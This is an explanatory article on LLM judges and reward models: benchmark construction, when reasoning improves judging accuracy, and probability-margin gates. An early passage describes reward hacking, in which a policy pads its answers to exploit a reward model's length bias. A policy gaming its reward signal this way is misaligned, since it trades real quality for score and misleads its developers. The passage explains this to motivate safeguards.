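# Adaptive compute in LLM judges and reward models: deciding quickly and reasoning only when unsure

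## Reward models, LLM judges and the cost of a judgement

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models to score a model's answers during training, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply. An LLM judge is a language model asked to compare or grade answers, whether or not it was trained for that task. Some judges give a verdict immediately, while others write out their reasoning first, which often makes them more accurate but can take hundreds of times more compute per judgement. With adaptive compute, the judge gives a quick first verdict on every case, and only the cases where that verdict looks unreliable get written reasoning or go to a stronger judge.

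### From preferences to a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person (or sometimes another language model) reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to a large number of these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

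P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used a reward model with 8 billion parameters to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A wrong version, with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one scored 4.66. By the formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one. Only the differences between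 scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*.

The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a fixed reference model. This penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors, which is known as reward hacking. If the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, as in the Schrödinger example, the policy can raise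 its score by padding its answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this step, and developers also use it to train judges. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse an output is than the group's average. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a judge with a reward of +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one. With these rewards, if six of eight outputs are correct, the average is 0.5, each correct output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm then makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while a limit on the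 size of each update and a Kullback-Leibler penalty keep the changes small. If all eight are correct, the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average instead.

### Scalar, pairwise and generative reward models

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build one from a language model, either by adding a layer that outputs a single number or by replacing the layers that would produce text with such a layer (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *RewardBench*). Comparing two answers means running the model twice and subtracting one score from the other.

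A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs one number, an estimate of r_A − r_B. It doesn't score each answer separately, so it can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which the Bradley-Terry formula rules out. The order of the answers can affect its output, so Xu and colleagues train theirs on every pair in both orders.

A generative reward model gives its judgement as text, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict. A person can check the reasoning, and such models often do better on comparisons that depend on a detail. An LLM judge that gives its reasoning works the same way, and research on the two has largely merged.

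A generative model can give a verdict without writing anything. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends by asking for "A" or "B", the probabilities of those two tokens are already a judgement. If the model gives A 0.72 and B 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, A's share of the two is 0.72 / 0.90, or 80%. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same figure when the log-probabilities are used as the scores: σ(ln 0.72 − ln 0.18) = σ(ln 4) = 0.8. Any language model can therefore serve as a pairwise reward model with no change to its architecture. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for this use, with a Bradley-Terry-style loss on the first token and a further penalty on any probability given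 to tokens other than A and B. The absolute difference between the two log-probabilities, called the margin, is an obvious candidate for measuring how firm the verdict is.

### Why writing costs more than reading

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, can process all its input tokens in one parallel pass, called prefill, because they are all available from the start. Generating output, called decoding, is sequential because each new token depends on the ones before it, so a 900-token rationale takes 900 consecutive steps.

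A first verdict takes one prefill and one output token. A judge that reasons needs the same prefill, but its compute then grows with every token it writes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the same model took more than 200 times as long per case when it reasoned as when it gave a first verdict.

More processors let a developer judge more pairs in parallel but do little to shorten the wait for any one rationale, and in the standard training loop the next update cannot start until the scores are ready. Each update also needs many judgements. An update on 64 prompts with eight answers each involves 512 answers, or 1,792 pairs if the judge compares every two answers to the same prompt. Xu and colleagues consider the delay serious enough to rule out using a reasoning judge for every comparison in this kind of training.

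When a judge starts with a quick verdict, the system can keep the intermediate results of prefill in memory, so that if the case turns out to need reasoning, the model can continue without reading the input again. Escalation, which means passing the case to a different and stronger judge, does not allow this reuse, because the second model has to read everything from the beginning.

### What the benchmarks test

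Most of the evidence on adaptive judges comes from three public benchmarks, so their construction matters for everything that follows.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024, has 2,985 prompts in its four main sections, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The score is the share of pairs in which the model rates the chosen answer higher, so random guessing gives 50%. The sections cover ordinary chat (358 prompts), trick questions and near-miss instructions (456), safety (740), and code and mathematics (1,431). In the easier chat pairs, the chosen answer comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one. In one subset, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and the small Alpaca 7B wrote the rejected ones. The code pairs contain a working program and a buggy one, and the mathematics pairs contain a reference solution and a model's wrong answer.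 In the safety section, the right choice is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a plain answer to a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

RewardBench is now close to saturation. In the results Zhu and colleagues collected, the best model reaches 95.1% and several others are above 93%. Some of this accuracy may come from shortcuts. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that in every mathematics pair the chosen answer puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it under the heading "# Answer". When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Training data have also overlapped with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the makers of the popular Skywork reward models had to remove 4,957 training pairs that matched RewardBench prompts.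 *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

RM-Bench removes the easiest of these shortcuts, the difference between a strong author and a weak one, by using GPT-4o to write both answers for most of its 1,327 prompts. In the chat section, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked that the errors were there. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and used unit tests or known solutions to pick a right one and a wrong one. In some safety pairs, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In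 the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, which is below chance.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on questions too difficult for crowdworkers to grade. Its 350 pairs cover college-level knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). The team had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The labels come from answer keys and unit tests, and a second language model checks the automatic grading. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdict changes. GPT-4o scored barely above chance as a judge, though it was at a disadvantage because the questions were chosen from those it sometimes gets wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a second set of 270 pairs that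 uses answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main weakness of JudgeBench is its small size. At 70% accuracy, the sampling error on 350 pairs is about five percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Wrong labels affect all three. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on them and flagged items where stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the official answer. Excluding items on which the models were unanimous, they flagged 32% of the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench, 14% of the knowledge pairs in JudgeBench and 13% of the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench, but under 1% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs. RM-Bench's rate may be high because it compares a terse correct answer with a full, well-organised one containing a single planted error,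 and the second could actually be more useful. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since strong models can share a mistake, but when Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh the evidence on each item, it classed 81% of the flagged ones as mislabelled or subjective. If a judge correctly and firmly rejects a bad label, the benchmark records a confident error, which is the kind of failure adaptive judges most need to avoid.

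*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the obvious replacement. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen ones from real users. Except in one section on questions with many valid answers, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best one listed in the paper reached 84.1%. The scores correlate strongly (0.87) with how well a reward model picks the best of 16 candidate answers, but they don't reliably predict the results of PPO training. There, a high-scoring reward model often fails to help if it was built from a different post-trained model than the policy, even when both descend from the same Llama base model. The benchmark also has problems with its labels. Land and Bikel flagged 21% of its precise-instruction items, and they found that the 8-billion-parameter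 Skywork model at the top of its leaderboard agreed with 78% of the flagged labels across the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Either contamination or tuning to the benchmarks would explain that difference.

RewardBench 2 is used alongside the older benchmarks but has not replaced them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), from June, reports both versions of RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September, uses the new one with RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), from November, still uses the original RewardBench and RM-Bench. Newer benchmarks cover particular gaps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a version for document-length answers, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can follow one user's preferences. Zhu and colleagues and Wu, Zhang and colleagues both report their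 main results on the original three benchmarks, so the flaws in those benchmarks also affect their results.

### The case for selective reflection

Reflection here means written reasoning that follows the first verdict and ends in a final verdict, which may differ from the first. In selective reflection, a rule called the gate accepts the first verdict when some measure of uncertainty is low and otherwise triggers reflection. The argument for selective reflection has four premises.

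1. Most comparisons are easy, so that a first verdict is enough. This depends on where the comparisons come from. At their default setting, Zhu and colleagues' gate accepted the first verdict on 67% of RewardBench, 59% of RM-Bench and 34% of JudgeBench. The setting is a choice, but the order of the three benchmarks was the same at every setting they reported. In RLHF all the answers to a prompt come from the same policy, as they mostly do in RM-Bench and always do in JudgeBench, so the share of easy cases in real training may well be lower than RewardBench suggests.
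2. A cheap signal finds the hard ones. The signal has to come almost free with the first verdict, or it eats up the saving. It also has to be low when the verdict is wrong for a reason that the model has no inkling of, and this is much harder than being low on close calls.
3. More compute corrects them. Some comparisons are hard because the judge missed an error, and reasoning can find it. Others are hard because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling of several older preference test sets at 60 to 70% for that reason, and no amount of reasoning will recover a label that was close to a coin toss among the annotators.
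4. The saving beats the alternatives. A developer could spend the same money on a larger judge that always answers at once, or on better training data for a small one. Selective reflection has to win against those options, and beating a judge that reasons at length about every case is a much lower bar.

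## When written reasoning makes a judge more accurate

The first premise of selective reflection is that a judge can decide most comparisons correctly without reasoning at length. If so, reasoning about every case should help little on most of them. The gain depends mainly on the subject. Reasoning improves accuracy a lot in mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and much less in safety and factual knowledge.

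### How judges came to reason in writing

At first, developers got judges to reason by asking for it in the prompt, which didn't always help. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small models not trained to reason. Llama 3 8B scored 68.8% on RewardBench when it answered directly and 58.8% when the prompt told it to reason first. Its accuracy on the safety section fell from 76.5% to 50.8%. Qwen2.5 7B scored about the same either way (77.4% and 77.5%).

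Training made written reasoning more useful to judges. In August 2024, *Generative Verifiers* treated judging as ordinary text prediction and used the probability of a verdict token as the score, which let a model also write out its reasoning before that token. After DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning a popular way to produce long reasoning, DeepSeek-GRM (April 2025), RM-R1 and J1 (both May 2025) used it to train judges that reason before giving a verdict.

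Written reasoning helped on the mathematics section of RM-Bench, according to scores that Wu and colleagues collected for *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading scalar reward model of 2024, scored 60.6%, while a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge scored 91.8%. Much of that gain came from the judge's underlying model, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. An RM-R1 judge of the same size, built on an ordinary Qwen model, scored 75.4% in mathematics. In chat, the two RM-R1 judges scored almost the same, at 74.2% and 75.6%.

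### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparisons between different models mix the effect of reasoning with differences in size and training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, avoided this by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be switched off. They ran the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions as judges on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, with nearly the same prompt and the same sampling temperature in both modes.

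Reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. With reasoning on, the smallest model used about 19 times as many tokens, and the other two used about six times as many. An immediate verdict would save more tokens than these ratios suggest, because the judge still wrote a short explanation when reasoning was off. For the 4B model, reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens on a set of safety prompts and 11.2 times as many on a set of synthetic instructions.

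On all three benchmarks, accuracy rose most in mathematics and coding, while in safety and knowledge it rose little and sometimes fell. The table below gives exact figures by subject from two other papers. The RewardBench rows come from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested an off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B on every pair in both orders. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench rows come from Wu and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3 8B to give both first verdicts and reasoned ones.

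| Benchmark section | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, maths and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | +19.0 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | +18.7 |
| RewardBench, safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | +3.5 |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | +1.0 |
| RM-Bench, maths | 75.7% | 89.4% | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9% | 75.8% | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1% | 94.5% | +1.4 |
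| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7% | 83.9% | +1.2 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9% | 81.0% | +13.1 |
| JudgeBench, maths | 78.4% | 82.1% | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% | −0.7 |

The 3.7-point gain in JudgeBench mathematics is weak evidence because the section has only 56 pairs, so the gain amounts to about two pairs. The knowledge result is firmer because it is based on 154 pairs, and Wu and colleagues' 4B judge also did worse there with reasoning, falling from 63.6% to 58.0%.

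One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows why reasoning helps so much in mathematics. Two answers count how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the total is eight. One answer misses the extra factor. Without reasoning, the judge preferred that answer because its explanation was more detailed. When the judge reasoned first, it did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other answer. In an easier example, one answer attributes the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with or without reasoning. Reasoning helps when checking an answer takes several steps that the judge can carry out, but it can't supply a fact the judge lacks.

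The judge also has to be good enough to carry out the steps. Jayarao and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 44.5% on hard chat without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both worse than guessing. Reasoning also made the 4B model less sensitive to answer order. Its verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped in 91% of cases, up from 83% without reasoning.

The difficulty labels in RM-Bench describe style, so they are a poor guide to where reasoning helps. Wu and colleagues' 8B judge gained 5.9 points from reasoning on the "hard" comparisons and 10.1 on the "easy" ones.

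### What reasoning fixes and what it spoils

These gains are net, because reasoning corrects some verdicts and makes others wrong. Wu and colleagues counted both kinds of change for their 8B judge.

| Benchmark | Both right | Reasoning fixes | Reasoning spoils | Both wrong | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| RM-Bench | 76.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% | 92.2% |
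| JudgeBench | 46.4% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

On RewardBench and RM-Bench, reasoning corrects a wrong first verdict in only about one case in nine, which supports the premise that most comparisons are easy. On JudgeBench, it does so in one case in four, and the first verdict is right less than two-thirds of the time.

The oracle ceiling is the accuracy a judge would reach with perfect routing, failing only where both modes are wrong. Wu and colleagues' actual gate reached 92.0%, 87.9% and 73.0%, far below the ceilings, and they conclude that better routing is the main remaining opportunity.

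The oracle ceiling counts a case as correct if either judge gets it right, so it overstates the accuracy a gate can reach. If two judges each toss a coin, at least one is right 75% of the time, but no gate could choose between them with better than 50% accuracy. Real judges also disagree partly by chance, which raises their ceiling in the same way. A gate must also decide before the reasoning is written. To match the oracle, it would have to know which first verdicts are wrong, and with only two possible verdicts, it could then reverse those without any reasoning.

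A real gate can only sort cases into more and less promising groups. For any group it sends to reasoning, the change in accuracy is the share of cases where reasoning corrects a wrong verdict minus the share where it makes a correct verdict wrong. Across all of JudgeBench, these shares are 25.7% and 18.1%, a net gain of 7.6 points, so most of the corrections only offset new errors.

The RewardBench and JudgeBench rows may also be wrong. If the two modes made independent errors, the share of cases where both are wrong would be the product of their error rates. That product is 1.0% for RewardBench and 9.9% for JudgeBench, very close to the 1.1% and 9.7% in the table. It would be odd for one model to make unrelated errors on the same pairs, especially when some of the labels are bad. On RM-Bench the errors overlap, with both modes wrong in 7.8% of cases, compared with the 2.4% expected from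 independent errors. A mix-up in the data, such as comparing the first verdict on one pair with the reasoned verdict on another, would make the errors on RewardBench and JudgeBench look independent.

Wu and colleagues also report conflicting counts of fixable errors, which adds to the doubt. Their analysis of the gate's mistakes matches their table on RM-Bench, at 952, but gives 436 instead of 671 on RewardBench and 135 instead of 180 on JudgeBench. They don't explain the difference. Given the accuracy of each mode, the lower counts imply that reasoning corrects 7.3% of verdicts on RewardBench and turns about 3% from right to wrong. On JudgeBench, it corrects 19.3% and turns about 12% from right to wrong. The net gains stay the same, but the oracle ceilings fall to about 95% on RewardBench and 84% on JudgeBench.

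### Overthinking, bad labels or chance

Even by the lower counts, a fair number of correct verdicts become wrong when the judge reasons first. The usual explanation is overthinking, where reasoning leads a model away from a right answer, but a wrong label or an unlucky sample would look the same in the table.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which reasoning led the judge to pick the wrong response. The question, a medical multiple-choice item from JudgeBench, involves testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. One response chose option I and the other chose option D, and the label favours D. Without reasoning, the judge picked the response with D because it was more detailed and committed to a single answer, as the user had asked. With reasoning, the judge tried to work out the medicine, decided the answer was option I, criticised the response with D for not fully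 explaining the choice of tuning fork, and picked the response with I.

Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. A simpler explanation is that the judge lacked the relevant medical knowledge, so its first choice was right largely by chance and reasoning led it to switch to the wrong answer. If many losses in the knowledge sections are like this, shorter reasoning won't recover them, but a judge with more knowledge will.

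Chance is the easiest cause to test for. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair. If its reasoning gets a pair right 70% of the time, a single run will overturn a correct first verdict 30% of the time. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits a judge's error into variance, which is inconsistency between repeated verdicts, and bias, which more compute does not remove. A judge's preference for its own writing is probably part of the bias. Running the reasoning several times on each pair would separate the two. If the judge gets a pair wrong in two runs out of eight, the error is mostly chance and a majority vote would correct it, but if it gets the pair wrong in all eight, the error has some other cause.

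Longer reasoning can also change a judge's verdicts in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs twice, first with about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof and then with about 10,400. Ten verdicts changed, but agreement with the reference grades was 84% both times. Looking only at the verdicts that got worse could have made overthinking seem to be the problem.

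If a judge that reasons rejects a label in every run, the next step is to recheck the label. In their audit, Land and Bikel flagged hardly any of RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, so bad labels can explain very few of the losses there. But they flagged so many of RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons that many of the losses in that section may be correct verdicts. In JudgeBench's knowledge section, the flagged pairs could account for some of the spoiled verdicts, but they are too few to explain a reasoning judge's accuracy of only 62%.

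The best evidence that judges overthink comes from *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which had small models mark solutions to mathematics, science and commonsense questions. It tested 13 of the models with limits of both 10 and 8,192 tokens. In mathematics, the quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 judges, usually by two to seven points. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, lost 2.4 points overall when it reasoned, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 3.1. Chance can't explain these two results, because neither model used random sampling in either setting and each made 64,824 judgements per setting. The labels came from an automatic check of each solution's final answer against an answer key.

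Laddha and colleagues gave every judge the reference answer, which may explain why reasoning lowered accuracy in mathematics when other studies found large gains. Checking a solution then mostly means seeing whether two results match, which takes little reasoning. The prompts may also explain some of the loss. The quick prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, and the labels also depend only on that answer. A judge that reasoned step by step may have marked down a correct answer because of a flaw in the working. Reasoning did help on WinoGrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to, where it raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

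A more direct test is to interrupt the reasoning at successive points and ask for an answer, as *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does with models that solve problems. Across six models, 41% to 74% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked. Most of these later steps changed nothing, but accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Choosing the peak with hindsight exaggerates this loss, for the same reason that the oracle ceiling is too high. If the same test were run on a judge, one that overthinks would repeatedly start with the right verdict and then abandon it, whereas one that lacks the knowledge would rarely settle on the right verdict at any point.

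### Stronger judges in late 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger and newer judges still gain from reasoning on some tasks, but the gain often levels off quickly.

The largest recent comparison found no benefit from extra reasoning effort. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mark 600 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, and moving from low to medium effort changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, the same change reversed 13.5% of verdicts but moved accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the reversals nearly cancelled out.

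This doesn't mean that strong judges can do without reasoning. Vaugrante and Hagendorff never turned reasoning off, and they gave the judges the correct answers, which makes the task much easier than choosing between two answers with no answer key. They also took most of their labels from agreement among the judges, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

More reasoning usually improves accuracy in tests where the judge starts with little or none. On the same kind of proof grading where Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from four times the reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B went from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), where models judge very long videos, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at minimal effort, 59.2% at low effort and 59.7% at high effort. Going from minimal to low effort raised the bill by only 6%, because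 most of the cost came from reading the 84,000-token input. Using a gate to skip reasoning would therefore save little on inputs that long.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used the GPT-5.6 models to judge AI agents that operate a computer. Accuracy generally rose with reasoning effort, but the judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a small budget cuts the reasoning short. The two larger models generally got worse with more effort at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, because they overestimated what was possible.

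A good prompt can provide some of the same improvement with less compute. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests whether judges notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes, high reasoning effort raised the score from 0.546 to 0.669 with one prompt. With the best hand-written prompt, which already scored 0.635 without reasoning, the gain was 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Jayarao and colleagues found something similar in the safety section of RewardBench. Their 4B judge scored 84.2% with a plain prompt and 87.7% when it also used reasoning, but 95.3% without reasoning when the prompt included a detailed rubric. The rubric also used less compute than reasoning. Safety judgements depend largely on what a policy allows, and a judge can't infer that by reasoning if it hasn't been given the policy.

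## The probability margin between two verdicts as a measure of difficulty

Reasoning corrects only a minority of first verdicts, so a gate has to select the cases worth reasoning about before the judge writes anything. The margin between the two verdict probabilities is the signal that takes the least extra compute, because the judge computes both probabilities anyway. Verdicts with a larger margin are right more often, though less often than the probabilities imply, and some wrong verdicts have very large margins.

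### Computing the margin

Zhu and colleagues use the margin as the gate in CAMEL. For a case x, they define it as

c(x) = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two verdict tokens and the logarithm is natural. Applying the function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula to the margin gives the favoured verdict's share of the two probabilities.

| Margin | Favoured verdict | Other verdict | Gap between them |
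|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.462 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.905 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.987 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 |

A gate could use the gap |P(A) − P(B)| instead. When the two probabilities sum to one, the favoured verdict has probability e^c / (e^c + 1) and the other has 1 / (e^c + 1), so

|P(A) − P(B)| = (e^c − 1) / (e^c + 1) = tanh(c/2)

This always rises with c, so the margin and the gap rank cases identically, and a threshold of 5 on the margin is the same as a threshold of 0.987 on the gap. The margin is easier to work with near certainty, where differences in the gap become so small that rounding can erase them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and no text, rounds to two decimals, so any verdict with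 a margin above about 5.3 gets a probability of 100%.

The two measures can differ when other tokens have some of the probability. If A has 0.72 and B has 0.18, the raw gap is 0.54, but the margin is ln 4, or 1.39, which corresponds to a gap of 0.60 when A and B are the only options. The margin depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If A has 0.01 and B has 0.0001, the margin is 4.6, even though the judge would almost certainly have started its answer with some other token.

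Judges that haven't been trained to answer in one token often begin with a token that isn't a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked five small judges for a single character. On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 models would have started with a non-verdict token on 12% to 49% of pairs, in at least one of the two answer orders. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5 mini did so on under 3%. The labels also mattered. Qwen3 8B started with a verdict on 51% of pairs when the labels were X and Y, and on 68% when they were 1 and 2. A gate can detect the problem by adding P(A) and P(B) and treating the margin as unreliable when the sum is low. Training on the verdict tokens, as CAMEL does, should make the problem rare.

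The gate also has to measure the margin before the judge starts reasoning. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that once a judge has argued for a verdict, the verdict token mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability is little guide to how unsure the judge was before.

Many hosted models return no log-probabilities, so most studies of the margin use open-weight judges. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial API that returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens. If the losing verdict is not among those tokens, the developer can calculate only a minimum value for the margin. Several tokens can also express the same verdict, for example with and without a leading space, so the paper adds up their probabilities before comparing the verdicts.

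### Error rates above and below a threshold

Zhu and colleagues sorted the first verdicts of Qwen3 14B into bins by margin and measured the accuracy in each bin, using three preference datasets covering general chat, code and mathematics. They repeated this with six other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, GLM, Phi, Gemma and Mistral families, and added RewardBench and RM-Bench. Accuracy generally rose with the margin for every model on every dataset, and the wrong verdicts clustered at small margins. This is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to one model, although the six-model comparison leaves out JudgeBench, where the margin later turned out to be least informative.

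The CAMEL paper reports how often the trained judge's first verdict was wrong on each side of the default threshold of 5. The last column below is calculated from the paper's numbers.

| Benchmark | Cases above 5 | Errors above 5 | Errors below 5 | Share of all errors that fall below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 75% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 68% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 79% |

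The gate works well on RewardBench, where it sends a third of the cases to reflection and those cases contain three-quarters of the errors. On JudgeBench it sends two-thirds of the cases, which contain 79% of the errors, while a random selection of the same size would contain 66%.

The same margin also corresponds to different error rates on different benchmarks. JudgeBench verdicts above the threshold are wrong 22.9% of the time, more often than RewardBench verdicts below it. A developer who sets the threshold on easy comparisons and applies it to hard ones will accept many more errors than expected.

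### Ranking and calibration

A signal can sort cases from doubtful to safe without giving accurate probabilities. Suppose a judge gives these six verdicts:

| Margin | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | right |
| 6 | 99.8% | right |
| 5 | 99.3% | wrong |
| 3 | 95.3% | right |
| 1 | 73.1% | right |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | wrong |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, four right and two wrong verdicts make eight pairs. If the right verdict has the larger margin in six of them and the smaller margin in the other two, the AUROC is 0.75.

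Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from accuracy. It is calculated by grouping verdicts into bins by stated probability, then averaging the difference between mean stated probability and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of verdicts in each. With one bin for 50–75% and another for 75–100%, the four verdicts in the upper bin have a mean stated probability of 98.6% and an accuracy of 75%. The two in the lower bin have a mean stated probability of 67.7% and an accuracy of 50%. The ECE is (4 × 23.6 + 2 × 17.7) / 6, or 21.6 percentage points.

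Dividing every margin by four, an adjustment called temperature scaling, leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the stated probabilities fall to between 53% and 85% and the ECE drops to 11.2 points. If the judge instead assigned every verdict a probability of 67%, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero but the AUROC would be only 0.5. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to show that a calibrated signal can be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

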